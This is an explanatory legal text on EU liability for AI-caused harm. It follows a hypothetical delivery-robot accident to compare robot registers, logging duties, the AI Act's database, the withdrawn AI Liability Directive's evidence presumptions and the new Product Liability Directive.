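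The staff's scores for the options were also close. They gave 24 points to easier proof, both alone and with a later review, and 21 to easier proof with immediate strict liability. They chose the option with a review partly because it took account of the Parliament's wishes and public support.

According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the review would take place after five years and consider both strict liability and compulsory insurance. Insurance Europe replied in its *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD* that combining the two works only for certain kinds of risk. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, so the review never took place.

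## What should be recorded: registers, logs and evidence for victims

Because the Commission put off strict liability for operators, victims of AI accidents will often still have to prove that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective. Their chances of proving either depend heavily on what records exist and who can see them.

Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a pavement, knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. A register of individual robots could show her which machine hit her and who was responsible for it. A database of AI systems could show who supplied the software and what it was for, though a single entry might cover ten thousand identical robots. The robot's log could show how fast it was moving, whether it detected her and whether it braked. The log is the best evidence of what went wrong, but she needs to know whom to ask for it.

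### A number for every robot

The European Parliament wanted the register it proposed in 2017 partly to make robots traceable. A pedestrian who noted the number of a robot that drove away after an accident could look up the robot, much as the police trace a car from its number plate. Parliament did not specify that robots had to display their numbers, but a bystander could hardly have used the register otherwise.

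Under paragraph 59(e), the register was also meant to show the fund behind each robot, including any limit on the fund's liability for property damage. Such a limit might have affected the pedestrian's claim for a smashed phone, but not her claim for the broken wrist, had the Commission proposed these funds, which it never did.

None of the 34 key findings of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concerns a general register of robots. The experts mentioned registration only in passing, when they suggested that the provider who enters a highly automated car in "the national registry" could be liable for it. They presumably meant ordinary vehicle registration.

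Even so, the same idea would help the pedestrian. If the law made whoever registered a delivery robot liable for it, she would not have to work out which of several firms controlled it. The experts also wanted a fund for victims of unidentified machines, and a register would leave fewer machines unidentified. They gave no reason for leaving out a register. A register is less useful for machines that stay in one place, since a patient hardly needs a number to trace the hospital's surgical robot, but the case for registering robots that travel the streets seems fairly good.

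### Logging by design

The experts paid much more attention to logs. Under key finding 20, producers should have to build logging into a technology if the information is typically essential for establishing whether one of its risks materialised. Logging must also be appropriate and proportionate, given its cost and technical feasibility, whether the same information is available elsewhere, the type and size of the risk, and any harm to other people's rights. This duty is narrower than the Parliament's black box proposal, which would have recorded every transaction of an advanced robot.

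Driverless cars easily meet this test. Crashes are frequent and often severe, and investigators could hardly reconstruct them without data from the cars. A recorder would also add little to the price of an expensive vehicle.

The experts' example of a case against logging, Illustration 15, is a children's doll equipped with AI. The doll might manipulate a child by repeating the names of certain brands. To prove this, the producer would have to record some of the child's conversations, and the experts thought the damage to privacy would outweigh any benefit. A stranger might also hack into the doll, but the experts thought better cybersecurity was the right response to that risk.

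They did not apply the test to delivery robots. These robots move among strangers, and because they already carry sensors, storing some of the data would probably be cheap. But a robot with cameras also films everyone it passes. A proportionate rule might require it to keep its speed and braking data, but only those images recorded around the time of a collision.

The experts wanted recording systems that no interested party could manipulate, and they wanted victims to receive the data in readable form. They also wanted access for insurers or others who had compensated the victim. Under key finding 21, recording and access would remain subject to the law on data protection and trade secrets.

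Under key finding 22, if the information is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court assumes that the information would have proved what the victim needed to prove, unless the other side shows otherwise (a rebuttable presumption).

In Illustration 16, two driverless cars belonging to A and B collide, injuring B. The cars would normally have exchanged signals to settle which entered the lane first. B sues A, who refuses to disclose her car's data. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first and then went first itself.

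Illustration 17 differs only in that A has nothing to disclose, because her car never logged the data. The presumption still applies, and A may have to compensate B. But if she has to pay only because the data are missing, under key finding 23 she can recover the money from the producer that failed to install the recorder.

Without the presumption, a delivery firm would have an incentive to lose a log showing that its robot never braked. The presumption is harsher on an owner like A, who has hidden nothing and must bear the loss if the producer is bankrupt. Still, it seems fair for her to bear that risk, because she chose the car and B did not.

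If the delivery firm withheld the braking data, a court could presume that the robot failed to brake. In a claim based on fault, the pedestrian would still have to show that the firm had been careless, for example by skipping maintenance.

### The AI Act's logs

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems, made logging a legal requirement, but mainly for supervision. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit checks, border control and the other uses listed in Annex III. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products that need an outside safety assessment.

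*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up version of the AI Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In this version, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and allow providers and users to monitor how the system performs. The article does not mention compensation. It sets minimum contents for logs only for certain biometric systems, which must record details such as when each use started and ended and who verified a match.

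Providers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, and so must deployers, the people or organisations that use a system professionally. A competent authority can demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons. An injured person has no such right under the Act, as the Commission acknowledged when it proposed the AI Liability Directive.

The pedestrian may not benefit from these rules at all. The robot in her case would be high-risk only if its AI served as a safety component and the robot needed an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term could still cover software that stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it, but not software that only chooses an efficient route. The Omnibus also amended the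 EU's Machinery Regulation, so some of a robot maker's duties may be there.

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Legislators intend to add corresponding requirements, including logging, to the separate safety laws for those products "in due course". The experts' clearest case for logging therefore falls largely under vehicle law.

### Who appears in the EU database

Article 71 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to set up an EU database. Under Article 49, the provider of an Annex III system must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public authorities, but not private firms, must also register their use of such a system. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26, public authorities may not use a system if they find that its provider has not registered it.

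Most of the database is public. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries for critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

A delivery robot is not on the Annex III list, so the pedestrian would normally find nothing about it in the EU database. Even if the law required an entry, it would describe the system and its provider without identifying the machine that hit her or the private firm that sent it out. The Parliament's 2017 register would have left out software without a body, whereas much of the EU database will concern such software. The database is useful for finding out which systems are on the market and which ones public authorities use, but it is a poor substitute for a robot register.

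A provider that concludes its system in an Annex III area poses too little risk to count as high-risk must still register it, because the European Parliament and Council considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. In the Omnibus, the two institutions only reduced the information that such providers must supply.

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, made a bigger change to the timetable by delaying the high-risk duties. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until the duties apply, victims cannot count on the AI Act's logs.

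### The right to evidence that the Commission proposed

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 as COM(2022) 496, would have given victims access to some of these records. It covered fault-based claims and left the definition of fault and the types of recoverable loss to national law.

Under Article 3, a court could order a provider or user to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Someone who had not yet sued first had to ask for the evidence and be refused, and had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could order disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, and had to consider trade secrets. It could also order people to preserve evidence. If a claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant, the court could order someone she was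 not suing to disclose it.

If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut this. The rule resembles the experts' key finding 22 but is weaker in one important respect, because it applied only to evidence that the defendant had and failed to produce. A firm whose robot had never logged anything would have had nothing to disclose and would have faced no presumption under Article 3.

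Article 4 dealt with causation. The victim of an opaque system may be able to prove that a firm was careless and that the machine hurt her, without being able to show that the carelessness made the machine behave as it did. A court would presume this link if three conditions held:

- The defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
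- It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
- The victim had proved that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

Suppose the manufacturer's instructions prohibit using the delivery robot after dark, because its cameras may miss pedestrians, and the firm sends it out at night anyway. The pedestrian proves that the firm ignored the instructions and that the robot hurt her by failing to stop. Darkness is a likely reason for the failure, so the court could presume that the breach caused it. The firm could still rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the cameras had detected her and a brake had failed. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) uses a similar example, in which the operator of parcel-delivery drones does not follow the instructions for use.

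For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link. For high-risk systems, it would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise. It would apply to people using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

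The recitals also distinguish safety breaches from administrative ones. If a firm ran a system outside its permitted area and the damage happened there, a court could find it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system. Failing to register with an authority would not be enough. So even if the Parliament had got its robot register, an operator's failure to register would not have triggered this presumption.

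Article 4 would have made some cases much easier to prove, but it would not have helped the pedestrian against a firm that had done nothing wrong.

### The withdrawal

Negotiations paused until the EU adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent an updated text. In September the Parliament's research service published a study that recommended broadening the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. But members of the Legal Affairs Committee disagreed in December about whether the EU needed to harmonise these rules.

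The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, published that February, that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

This was a forecast about negotiations that had barely begun. National governments had held only preliminary discussions, and Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat responsible for the file in the Parliament, had not yet published his draft report and was aiming for a plenary vote in February 2026. The forecast was still plausible, because some people wanted a much broader law while others wanted none. In May 2025 the Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. That opinion came after the Commission's announcement, but it suggests that the Commission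 had judged opinion reasonably well.

The formal withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted against suing the Commission over it.

### What survives in product liability law

Similar evidence rules remain in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed alongside the AI Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products, so two identical delivery robots could fall under different rules.

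The new directive treats software as a product. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after sale from updates under their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. This follows much of the experts' advice, but the experts also wanted to stop producers from using the defence that a defect was undiscoverable where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The directive keeps that defence, although member states may remove it for specific types of product.

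A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require it in an understandable form. Unlike the withdrawn proposal, this is not limited to high-risk AI. The burden of proof normally stays with the victim, but the court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
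- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A robot driving into a pedestrian in broad daylight might well count as an obvious malfunction. If the pedestrian establishes the defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

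The directive also helps her find somebody to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or authorised representative, or in some cases the firm that stored and dispatched the robot. If she cannot identify any of them, she can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself if it does not name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules partly replace a register, provided that she knows what kind of robot hit her and who sold it.

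Logs may be deleted before a victim sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. The Product Liability Directive doesn't include the order to preserve evidence proposed in the AI Liability Directive, and defendants have to disclose only evidence they hold. If a delivery firm holds the robot's log and the victim sues the manufacturer, she needs national law to get the log from the firm.

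She also needs national law to sue the delivery firm for carelessness, because the directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not operators as such. The presumption in Article 4 would have helped her if she could prove that the firm sent the robot out at night against the instructions, but not that the darkness made it hit her. Whether a court will make that link easier to prove now depends on where she lives.

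Other victims have no claim under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A company cannot claim for a damaged warehouse, and a job applicant normally cannot claim because a biased recruitment program rejected her, although the European Commission gave AI recruitment as one example of where the AI Liability Directive would help.
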